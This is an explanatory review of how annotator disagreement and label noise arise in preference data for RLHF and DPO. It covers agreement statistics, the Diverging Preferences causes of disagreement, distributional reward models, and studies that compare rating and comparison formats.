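# Disagreement and noise in preference labels: where they come from and how they affect preference optimisation

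## What a preference label is and what counts as noise

Preference optimisation is a stage in training large language models. Once a model can produce fluent text, its developers collect pairs of its responses, ask annotators which response in each pair is better, and adjust the model to make responses like the preferred ones more likely. Each recorded choice is a preference label. The best-known form of preference optimisation is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is newer and simpler, and uses the same labels. Annotators can be people or other language models, and they often disagree. On widely used datasets, two people judging the same pair choose different responses roughly a fifth to two fifths of the time.

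Much of the research on preference labels calls disagreement "noise". Some researchers study disagreement among real annotators. Others reverse a chosen share of the labels and measure the effect on the model. Reversing labels lets them control the amount of noise exactly, but the results may not hold for disagreement among real people.

### From a prompt to a training signal

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) reproduces a preference pair from MultiPref, a dataset that keeps several people's labels for each pair. The prompt asks for recipes for five blue cocktails. Response A starts with the ingredients of a Blue Hawaiian, while Response B opens with a cheerful sentence about how much fun blue cocktails are, then gives its recipes. The paper includes two of the pair's labels, one from an annotator who preferred A and one from an annotator who preferred B.

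Training usually needs a single winner for each pair, and most pipelines record one, either because only one person labelled the pair or because the developers merged several labels. If the record names A, then A becomes the "chosen" response and B the "rejected" one, and the data doesn't show whether any annotator preferred B.

To learn from the record, developers need an assumption about how labels relate to quality. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

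P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are scores for two responses to the same prompt, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. So the formula allows for some labels that favour the worse response, and for more of them when the two responses are close. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers trained a scoring model on helpfulness comparisons and found that, at each score gap, people chose the higher-scoring response about as often as the formula implies.

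Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built DPO on the same formula. For each pair the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

and training averages it over all pairs. The prompt is x, the winner according to the label is y_w, and the loser is y_l. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y after prompt x. π_ref is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. β is a positive number that sets how tightly training holds the model to that copy. Each term of the form β log [π / π_ref] works as a score, positive when the model has become more likely than its copy to write that response. The expression inside σ is therefore a difference of two scores, as in Bradley–Terry, and the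 loss falls as the model favours A over B more strongly than its copy did.

At the first step π and π_ref are equal, so both terms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, whichever response won. After that, the weight of each pair depends on how badly the model's current scores order the two responses. Rafailov and colleagues found that a cruder method without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. Because of this weighting, a label that contradicts what the model has learned from the rest of the data affects the update more than a label that fits.

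The older method first fits a separate reward model. The standard example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Annotators ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs and trained a reward model to assign scores r by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). They then used reinforcement learning to tune the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. In both methods, the label only determines which response is y_w.

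### Four ways to get a split

At least four different stories fit the two annotators who split over the cocktails.

One annotator may have clicked the wrong button or misread the instructions. Annotators who make such mistakes would retract the label on seeing it again, and clearer guidelines or a better interface make these mistakes rarer.

The two answers may also be about equally good. Many projects rule out ties. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA left out the option "equally good" to stop annotators from avoiding a choice. An annotator who sees no difference must then pick one anyway, so the label records a preference the annotator didn't have. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers compared their own judgments of summaries and found that they agreed much less often when the summaries were close in quality. They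 agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same model, and on about 80% of the easiest, between a model's summary and a human-written one.

Annotators may also want different things. In the cocktail pair, one wants the ingredients and the other enjoys a little talk first. Neither has made a mistake, and both would choose the same way again. Xu and colleagues call this human label variation and classify the cocktail pair as a difference of taste in style. People can also share the same criteria but weigh them differently. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time. When they answered separate questions, agreement rose to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, presumably because they no longer had to trade one against the other. A Bradley–Terry model with a single score per response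 cannot represent this kind of split. If half of all people strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the two responses get equal scores, just as they would if they were nearly identical.

Finally, an annotator may have no settled view, and may answer differently on another day or after hearing someone else's opinion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) offers a hint of this. The annotators, mostly graduate students, compared chatbots' answers to the MT-Bench test questions. Whenever a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the person GPT-4's judgment. People called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Similarly, the OpenAI researchers reached about 95% agreement on summaries they had discussed. Some of these changes of mind surely corrected slips, but others may have been views that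 formed during the discussion.

The stored label looks the same in all four cases. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to separate errors from legitimate variation, even when annotators write down their reasons. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) does, however, classify the causes of disagreement in two datasets.

### Noise compared with what?

Label noise is a departure from a true label, so measuring it requires first deciding what counts as the true label. Studies use four main standards for this, and a label that is clean by one can be noisy by another.

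A majority vote is the easiest reference label to obtain. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had at least three experts compare each pair of long research reports and kept the majority's choice. Voting reduces errors. If annotators err independently on 25% of pairs, the majority of three errs on about 16%. In OpenAI's summary data, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But when opinion is evenly divided, three annotators still produce a majority, and a different three might have chosen the other response. The outvoted label then counts as noise even though nobody made a mistake.

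The second reference is expert judgment. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, found that ordinary human annotators matched domain experts about 70% of the time, and a system of AI annotators about 64%. Expert judgment is a sensible standard where questions have correct answers, but on matters of judgment experts also disagree with each other. On one set of summary comparisons, OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, no more often than the hired annotators agreed with them (77%).

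Some experimenters instead use a gold reward model, whose scores they define as correct. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained one with 11 billion parameters on existing preference pairs. Any label that favours the lower-scoring response counts as noise, and experimenters can work out the correct label for any pair, including new ones.

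This definition counts some choices as noise even when they follow Bradley–Terry, which predicts that people will sometimes choose the lower-scoring response. Gao and colleagues simulate one type of noise by picking the better response with probability σ((r_better − r_worse) / γ), and they searched for the γ that produces each target noise rate. Setting γ to 1 gives plain Bradley–Terry, and this value lies between their settings for 20% and 25% noise on summaries, and between those for 25% and 30% on dialogue. So if the gold scores are on the right scale, an annotator who behaved exactly as the standard training formula assumes would have at least a fifth of their labels counted as noise.

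The last option is to treat the original dataset's labels as correct and count only the ones the experimenter reversed as noise. This takes no extra work, but it hides errors that were already in the labels. Suppose 25% of the original labels depart from expert judgment, and the experimenter reverses 10% of all labels at random. Because some reversals correct existing errors, the share that departs from expert judgment rises to only 30%, an increase of 5 percentage points rather than the nominal 10.

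### What agreement rates can settle

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators give the same label. It depends heavily on the number of options: two people tossing coins agree half the time, and two people choosing at random among four options agree a quarter of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. Correcting for chance can reverse a comparison. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites an early project in which researchers agreed on about 60% of four-way choices. That is lower than the 72% agreement among annotators in the two-way summary comparisons, but the kappa is slightly higher, at 0.47 compared with 0.44.

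Kappa can be close to zero even when annotators almost always agree. This happens when one label dominates, because the agreement expected by chance is then also close to 100%. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when an assistant should use what it remembers about a user, two annotators agreed on 97.75% of one set of judgments. The agreement expected by chance was 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010. Preference pairs mostly avoid this problem because the order of the two responses is usually arbitrary, so each position wins about half the time.

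Neither measure shows why people disagree. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and two annotators each get 25% of pairs wrong, independently. Both are right on 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of pairs and both are wrong on 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%, so they agree on 62.5%. Now suppose nobody makes errors, but everyone has the same preference on only a quarter of the pairs and people are evenly split on the rest. Two people picked at random always agree on the first quarter and agree half the time on the others, so they also agree on 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5% of pairs. Kappa is 0.25 in both cases. Better annotators would correct the labels in the first case, but in the second there are no errors to correct.

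Adding a third annotator does not help distinguish error from divided opinion. With two options, three labels either all match or split two to one, and the agreement rate between two people already determines how often each happens. All three match on 43.75% of pairs in both cases. With four annotators, the cases differ slightly: labels split two–two on 21% of pairs if the cause is error and on 28% if it is divided opinion. OpenAI usually collected one label per summary pair.

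Either explanation fits any of the published rates. The table shows what each would imply for six sets of labels, treating every comparison as a choice between two options.

| Who judged what | Agreement | If all disagreement is error: error rate per annotator | If nobody errs: share of pairs with a clear winner | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, one overall preference | 61.65% | 26% | 23% | *Safe RLHF* |
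| Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers, chat responses | about 63% | 25% | 26% | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* |
| Crowdworkers, safety judged separately | 66.53% | 21% | 33% | *Safe RLHF* |
| Hired annotators, summaries | 72% | 17% | 44% | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* |
| Hired annotators, InstructGPT responses | 72.6% | 16% | 45% | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
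| Mostly graduate students, chatbot answers, ties left out | 81% | 11% | 62% | *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* |

The error column is also based on the assumptions that both annotators err equally often and that their errors are independent. The first is doubtful when researchers are paired with crowdworkers, and the second is even less plausible for language models. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed with each other on nearly 80% of 300 samples, while language models agreed with each other on more than 90%. The higher agreement does not necessarily mean that the models were more accurate, since two annotators who always picked the longer response would agree perfectly.

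Filtering also changes agreement figures. The 81% in the last row falls to 63% when ties count as a third option. NVIDIA's datasets show the effect most clearly because their makers published figures from before and after filtering. These figures are weighted kappas, which penalise a disagreement more the further apart the two answers are. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the kappa for helpfulness ratings started at 0.465. Clearer guidelines, reviews of each annotation and the removal of outliers raised it to 0.706, and dropping the samples with the widest disagreement raised it to 0.791. These steps removed about half of all annotations.

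The preference labels for the same material, which run from −3 to 3, had a kappa of 0.489 before filtering. It rose to 0.843 when the team kept only the three most similar labels per pair and dropped pairs where even those lay far apart, and to 0.878 when they also dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero, such as −1, −1 and 1. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.890 for the later and larger collection after similar filtering. *Diverging Preferences* reports lower values from individual annotations, 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for preferences derived from HelpSteer2 ratings. A kappa near 0.9 therefore reflects the filtering at least as much as the annotators' agreement.

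Published noise rates need even more care. Gao and colleagues state at the outset that 20–40% of the preference pairs used in alignment are noisy, and support this with a table of rates from earlier work. For human annotators on MT-Bench they give 19–37%. Those numbers are 100 minus the 81% and 63% above, so they measure how often two people differ, without reference to a correct label. Even if every difference were an error, each person's error rate, with ties left out, would be about 11%. For AI annotators on the same benchmark the table gives 15–34%, which matches the rate at which GPT-4 differs from people, so human labels are treated as correct here even though they are counted as noisy in the row for human annotators.

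Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels at odds with a model's predictions, to decide which labels in five datasets were wrong. It flagged 39% of Anthropic's data, 48% of SHP, 6% of UltraFeedback, 3.6% of the first HelpSteer and 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF. The sample count for Anthropic's data, 321,600, is twice its number of training pairs, which suggests that Cleanlab classified each response separately as good or bad. The rejected response in a pair of two good ones would then look mislabelled even if the comparison was correct, so the 39% should not be read as the share of pairs that annotators got wrong.

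### Disagreement found and noise made

Natural disagreement arises when real annotators label real pairs. Injected noise consists of labels that an experimenter changes by a known rule. The noise rate is the share of labels that differ from the chosen reference. The simplest rule is uniform flips, where every label has the same chance of being reversed. Under pair-dependent noise, which papers often call instance-dependent, the chance varies with the prompt or the responses. The sigmoid rule of Gao and colleagues is of this kind. With γ at 1, it reverses 45% of labels where the two responses' scores differ by 0.2 and 5% where they differ by 3, while uniform flips at 20% would reverse 20% of labels in both groups.

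Accidental labelling errors come closest to uniform flips, provided people make them as often on easy pairs as on hard ones. The sigmoid rule better describes choices between responses of nearly equal quality. Neither model fits disagreement between people who want different things, because each person gives the same label when asked again, and a taste that affects their label on one pair tends to affect their labels on others.

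Researchers inject noise because they cannot know for certain which labels in real data are wrong, or vary the number of wrong labels without changing the prompts and responses. With injected noise, they know which labels were reversed and can compare models whose training data differ only in those labels.

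## Why annotators preferred different responses in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Agreement rates cannot separate mistakes from differences of opinion, so someone has to read the pairs on which annotators disagreed. Few public datasets allow this, since most keep only one label per pair. For *Diverging Preferences* (ICML 2025), Zhang et al. obtained and published the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, sorted a sample of the disagreements by cause, and tested how reward models handle such pairs. Their main claim is that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and a minority from error.

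### Which pairs count as divergent

MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs, each judged by four annotators. The annotators either called a tie or chose one response and recorded whether it was slightly or significantly better. All 189 annotators were recruited through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies, and they judged an average of 225 pairs each.

HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including the high-disagreement ones that NVIDIA left out of the main release. Roughly 1,000 US crowdworkers rated responses for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from these ratings, counting a gap of one point as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one. Three annotators initially rated each sample, and Wang and colleagues, who built HelpSteer2, added two more if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points.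 Samples had 3.41 annotators on average, so about a fifth must have had five.

A pair is divergent if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. Three votes for "A is slightly better" and one for "B is slightly better" would not make a pair divergent, but changing any one of those votes to "significantly better" would. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 are divergent, or about 31% of the two datasets combined.

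The gap between 39% and 24% does not show that MultiPref's annotators were more divided, because adding a fourth annotator makes a split more likely. If each annotator departed from the common view on 10% of pairs, independently of the others, three annotators would split on 27% of pairs and four on 34%. If each made independent errors on about 12% of pairs, that would be enough for four annotators to split on 39%. The share of divergent pairs, like an agreement rate, therefore cannot show whether the cause was error or legitimate disagreement. The case for legitimate disagreement depends on what the pairs contain.

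### Ten causes

Zhang and colleagues drew up their list of causes by reading 100 divergent pairs from each dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each to see how far they agreed on the causes. The table gives the frequencies that *Diverging Preferences* reports.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
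| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken text in a response | 14% | 24% |

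The columns add up to 161% and 162% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. For example, a long answer is often also more heavily formatted.

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For a MultiPref prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, the first response gives a numbered list of things to consider in 356 words, while the second explains in 53 words that it depends on the person. Earlier research had found that annotators favour longer responses on average. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want, so a reward model that learns the average preference will wrongly predict the preferences of people who like short answers.

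Underspecified prompts cause a different kind of disagreement. In one HelpSteer2 example, the user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server in the first person as robust and scalable, while the other agreed to play along and displayed a command prompt. Both interpretations are reasonable, and the annotators could not ask the user which one was intended.

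The refusal figures depend heavily on the prompts. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from a collection that Anthropic made to test whether models avoid harm, so both responses are often refusals and annotators have to choose between two styles of refusing. More than 95% of HelpSteer2's prompts come from ShareGPT, where people post their conversations with ChatGPT, and the sample contained no pairs of refusals. A developer whose users send a different mix of prompts should expect different percentages.

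The last row covers errors in the responses. For example, one prompt asks for an efficient way to find a generator of a certain mathematical group. One response proposes the Pollard rho algorithm and the other the sieve of Eratosthenes, neither of which was designed for the task. An annotator who doesn't know this will judge the answers on something else, and annotators who do know may differ on how much it matters. Multiplying each figure in this row by its dataset's share of divergent pairs gives between 5% and 6% of all pairs in each dataset.

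### How reward models score divergent pairs

To see how these disagreements affect reward models, Zhang and colleagues trained several from Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each dataset, they trained one Bradley–Terry model on the majority label of each pair and another on all the individual labels, treating each as a separate training example. They then used the models to score pairs not seen in training.

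The next table shows how strongly the models favoured one response, measured as the average Bradley–Terry probability of the higher-scoring response. A value of 0.5 would mean no preference. In "agreed" pairs, no annotator preferred the response that the majority rejected.

| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
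|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Majority called a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Divergent | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Divergent, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

On MultiPref, the reward models' preferences are as strong when annotators are divided as when they agree. Their preferences are weaker on ties, so the models can detect when two responses are about equally good. On HelpSteer2, their preferences are somewhat weaker on divergent pairs than on agreed ones, so the claim that reward models treat the two alike holds less well there. A third kind of model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings directly, shows the same pattern. With majority labels, its ratings of the two responses differed by an average of 0.811 points on agreed pairs and 0.706 on divergent ones, but by 0.834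 on divergent pairs where both sides had significant preferences.

Training on all labels made the models less confident about every type of pair. On MultiPref, their average confidence fell by 0.117 for agreed pairs and by 0.135 for divergent ones. In theory, this training should have helped. If three of four annotators prefer A, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.75, and if all of them prefer A, it is lowest when the probability is close to 1. The most likely explanation is that the models could not tell from the text of a new pair whether annotators would disagree about it, and learned only that labels in general are less reliable than the majority vote makes them appear.

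Tuning a language model with such a reward model equally reinforces a style that everybody likes and one that a quarter of people dislike.

### Predicting the spread of opinion

Zhang and colleagues also built reward models that predict a range of opinion for each response. These are called distributional reward models. Their main version treats the reward of response A as a normal distribution with mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A, and does the same for B. The difference between the two rewards then also follows a normal distribution:

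r_A − r_B ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

During training, ρ is the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1. It reflects people's tendency to rate similar responses alike. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 corresponds to a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 in either direction to a slight preference, and anything larger to a significant one. The model therefore predicts how many annotators will give each label, and training brings this prediction closer to the labels they gave.

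Suppose two responses have the same mean, and ρ is 0. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 52% of annotators will call a tie and 3% will have a significant preference. If both are 2, it predicts 14% ties and 60% significant preferences, split evenly between the two responses. A model with one score per response would treat the two cases alike.

The researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a model detects divergent pairs. AUROC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen divergent pair as more likely to be divergent than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. For ordinary reward models, the researchers took a small reward margin as the sign of a divergent pair.

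The ordinary models did slightly worse than chance, with scores between 0.438 and 0.489. The mean-and-variance model scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. A second distributional model, which predicts how many annotators will give a response each of the five helpfulness ratings, scored 0.648 on HelpSteer2. The best score on each dataset is about 0.16 higher than that of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The mean-and-variance model also matched the ordinary models at predicting which response annotators preferred, with an accuracy of 66% on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2.

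The 0.16 gain is real progress, but much of it looks impressive only because the starting point was so low. Even the best detector ranks the wrong pair higher in more than a third of comparisons. A developer who used it to remove divisive pairs would lose many uncontroversial ones and keep many divisive ones. The researchers intend it as a substitute for paying four people to label every pair, and it is still cheaper than that.

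They also applied the second model to evaluation, where a language model often acts as the judge. On MultiPref, a language-model judge picked a winner in 73.8% of divergent pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. The researchers then ranked the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, by how divisive the second model predicted the answers would be, and read the top 50. In 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time. In six others, a model asked the user what they meant, and the judge preferred another response in five of them. Models that refuse or ask for clarification when people's preferences differ will therefore score worse on the benchmark.

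### Does most disagreement come from preference?

*Diverging Preferences* states that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an unclear prompt influence more than 75% of disagreements. Xu and colleagues restate this as pure annotation error causing fewer than 25% of them. The evidence for both claims is weaker than the percentages suggest.

The sample is small. If the 24% for errors in HelpSteer2 comes from 50 pairs, the true share could be from 14% to 37%, and even with 100 pairs, from 17% to 33%. The three researchers also disagreed about the causes. When a match required exactly the same set of causes, their kappa was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which they used to give partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. This agreement is moderate, and respectable for a task with ten overlapping categories, but a different team could easily get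 different frequencies.

A larger problem is that the researchers never asked the annotators for their reasons. They read pairs of responses that they knew people had disagreed about and looked for a reason themselves. Almost any two responses differ in length or layout, so a reader who looks for a stylistic reason will usually find one, even if the dissenting annotator clicked the wrong button. The list has no category for wrong clicks, misread instructions or carelessness, because these are not visible in the responses. Xu and colleagues use "annotation error" to mean this kind of slip, so subtracting the "errors" row from 100% does not give the share of disagreement that is legitimate. The list also omits changes in one person's judgment under different working conditions, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes to audit, and labels with no preference behind them,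 which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises as a possibility.

HelpSteer2's annotators rated the responses, chose between them and explained their choice in the same task. Wang and colleagues analysed about 6,600 of these justifications for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, using a language model to classify them. By its classification, 61.4% discuss correctness, 23.6% verbosity and only 5.9% matters of tone such as friendliness or humour. In the taxonomy, by contrast, verbosity comes well ahead of errors. The difference may arise because the justifications come from pairs that survived filtering for agreement, and each was written by someone who sided with the overall verdict. Correctness could plausibly settle the pairs people agree on, while length matters more where they split. The figures fit this explanation but don't confirm it, because the justifications are in annotators'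 own words while the taxonomy relies on researchers' guesses.

Better tests are possible with the same data. The full set of about 24,700 justifications includes some from pairs where the preferences cancelled out, so one could compare the reasons given on each side. One could also check whether each annotator's choices in MultiPref follow a pattern. Someone who likes short answers should favour them across many pairs, whereas wrong clicks would show no such consistency.

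The taxonomy shows that most of the pairs annotators disagreed on contain differences of style or interpretation, so it is unsafe to treat every dissenting label as an error. It does not measure what share of dissenting labels the annotators would stand by.

### Keep the variation, or remove the errors first?

Researchers draw opposite practical conclusions from this uncertainty. Xu and colleagues want developers to preserve variation for its own sake. They think a preference dataset is like a survey of the public, so its makers should publish each annotator's labels and choose annotators who represent the people the model will serve. When a system must give one answer, they suggest following courts, which issue a binding majority ruling but also record dissenting opinions. They accept that this costs more.

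Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, offer evidence from Malaysia that picking a single best response leaves out others that people find acceptable. Their opening example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. The researchers collected 107 prompts on contentious local matters, each with three responses. Three of the 20 participants were assigned to each prompt and judged whether each response was acceptable. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more participants, so picking one would discard the others.

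The 79% mostly shows that people are tolerant when they don't have to choose, not that different responses appeal to people with different cultural or historical views. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of cultural or historical differences, and Chua and colleagues use them to argue that many of the discarded responses made sense from a local point of view. Participants may also have preferred one of the responses they accepted, and the study did not train a reward model to see what would be lost.

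One argument for removing errors first is that conflicting labels can harm reward models. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on curating preference data, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial cues such as text format. Well-structured and verified labels improved results on every benchmark the team tried. Wang and colleagues likewise found that their reward model's RewardBench score fell from 93.7 to 92.3 when they used every annotation instead of the three most similar ones per pair. However, benchmarks like this one designate a single correct choice for each pair, so they cannot measure harm to people with minority tastes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also concedes that some preferences are ill-defined or not shared by everyone.

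Clearer instructions can also remove some disagreement. While collecting HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had to clarify how to rate helpfulness when the prompt was unclear, which is the first cause in the taxonomy. The later preference guidelines required annotators to penalise unnecessary length and to pick the shorter of two responses that were otherwise tied. Under those rules, an annotator who picks the longer of two equally good responses is making an error, even if they sincerely prefer it, because the developer's taste decides the right answer. This is defensible if the developer wants a product with a consistent style, but less so if the labels are supposed to represent what users want.

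The two positions are compatible if we can recognise errors without counting every minority view as one. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a partial solution. If a label names one response as the winner but the quality grades rank it lower, the researchers treat the contradiction as an error. They treat the remaining disagreement as genuine and train a reward model to predict a probability distribution over quality levels. The check is easy to apply and doesn't count unusual preferences as errors, but it only catches labels that contradict the grades. If an annotator misreads the prompt and then grades and chooses consistently, the label will pass the check and the model will learn the mistake as a legitimate opinion.

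## Labelling the same 720 pairs in different ways

Zhang and colleagues had to infer the causes of disagreement from the responses. Another approach is to have people label the same pairs in different ways and check whether the same ones still divide annotators. If so, the cause probably lies in the pairs; otherwise, the annotators or the task must matter too. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tried this with 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, split evenly between its helpfulness and harmlessness data.

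### Rating responses and comparing them

Thirty-three graduate students on a computer science course labelled about 40 pairs each, after an hour of training. Each pair went to two students, who labelled it in both formats. In the single format, a student saw one response to a prompt and rated its quality from 1 to 5. In the comparison format, they saw both responses, chose the better one or neither, and recorded whether it was a little or much better. They did the two tasks at different times, with the items in a new order.

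To put the formats on one scale, the researchers turned each comparison into a score from −2 (A is much better) to 2 (B is much better). They converted the single ratings to the same scale by subtracting A's rating from B's and capping the difference at −2 and 2. The kappas in the table are weighted.

| Who and what | Same choice | Opposite choices | Kappa, choice | Kappa, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
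| Two students, both rating singly | 54% | 14% | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Two students, both comparing | 59% | 19% | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| One student, rating and then comparing | 60% | 12% | 0.50 | 0.54 |

In the remaining cases, one label was a tie. The score of 0.48 is for ratings of individual responses, and the other scores are for the gap between two responses.

Developers usually collect comparisons because they expect people to agree more on them than on ratings, but the students did not agree more on comparisons. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of the beauty of images, found a small advantage for comparisons. Fleiss's kappa was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for choices derived from ratings of the same 612 pairs.

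Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude from the last row that the formats may measure different things, since a student's two labels for a pair often differ. The table also shows that, on the full data, students agreed with themselves across formats more than they agreed with each other within a format. Dsouza and Kovatchev report the opposite, which holds only after they remove the pairs with the widest disagreements. Removing those pairs takes out the cases where two students disagreed strongly within a format, so it raises agreement within formats almost automatically.

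### Similar totals, different pairs

The items the students disagreed about when giving ratings were mostly different from those they disagreed about when making comparisons. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' labels were at least three points apart, which happened for about 10% of ratings and 13% of comparisons. They combined the share of each ambiguous set that also belonged to the other into an overlap of 0.25, compared with about 0.11 for unrelated sets of these sizes. The size of the disagreement on an item in one format correlated at only 0.2 with its size in the other. They concluded that very few items are "universally ambiguous" and that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item.

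Similar kappas are compatible with this because kappa measures how much annotators disagree, not which pairs they disagree on. Agreement within a group also doesn't guarantee agreement between groups. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) analysed labels that annotators in several cities had independently given to the emotions on people's faces in videos. For contentment, kappa was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, but −0.03 between the two cities. For sadness, it was about 0.52 within both Mexico City and Budapest, and 0.47 between them.

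Part of the mismatch among the 720 pairs comes from how the researchers defined ambiguity. For ratings, they measured how far apart two students were on one response. For comparisons, they measured how far apart the students were on the difference between two responses. Suppose a lenient student rates A and B at 5 and 4, and a strict one rates them at 2 and 1. They are three points apart on both responses, but both think A is slightly better. Now suppose one student rates the responses at 2 and 4, and the other at 4 and 2. They are two points apart on each response, which is below the threshold, but in a direct comparison each would call a different response much better. In both examples the students are consistent across formats, yet the pair of responses is ambiguous in only one format. The researchers could have avoided this by converting the ratings into differences before looking for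 ambiguous pairs, as they did for the table above.

Two labels are also weak evidence that a pair is ambiguous. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) studied how annotators split over toxic comments. They warn that estimates from a few labels per comment are extremely noisy, and found that up to 20 annotators per comment may be needed to trace a split to particular groups. Using the same two students in both formats removes some of this noise, but each student's own inconsistency remains, and mistakes by either student affect the gap between their labels.

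Wong and colleagues build on a formula from 1904 that shows how such noise hides a relationship:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability in format 1 × reliability in format 2)

Reliability here means the correlation between a measurement and a repeat of it. If the reliability of the students' disagreement scores were 0.3 in each format, a true correlation of 0.67 would appear as 0.2. The real reliability is unknown because no student did the same task twice. In studies where people repeat a task, they often change their answers even when the format stays the same.

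The instructions probably added to the inconsistency. Dsouza and Kovatchev told students to judge "quality" but left it undefined to encourage personal interpretations. Half the pairs came from harmlessness data, so a student might reasonably rate a polite refusal highly when seeing it alone, then prefer a more informative answer when seeing both. Guidelines like those for HelpSteer2 would settle many such cases in advance, so the findings apply best to projects with loose instructions.

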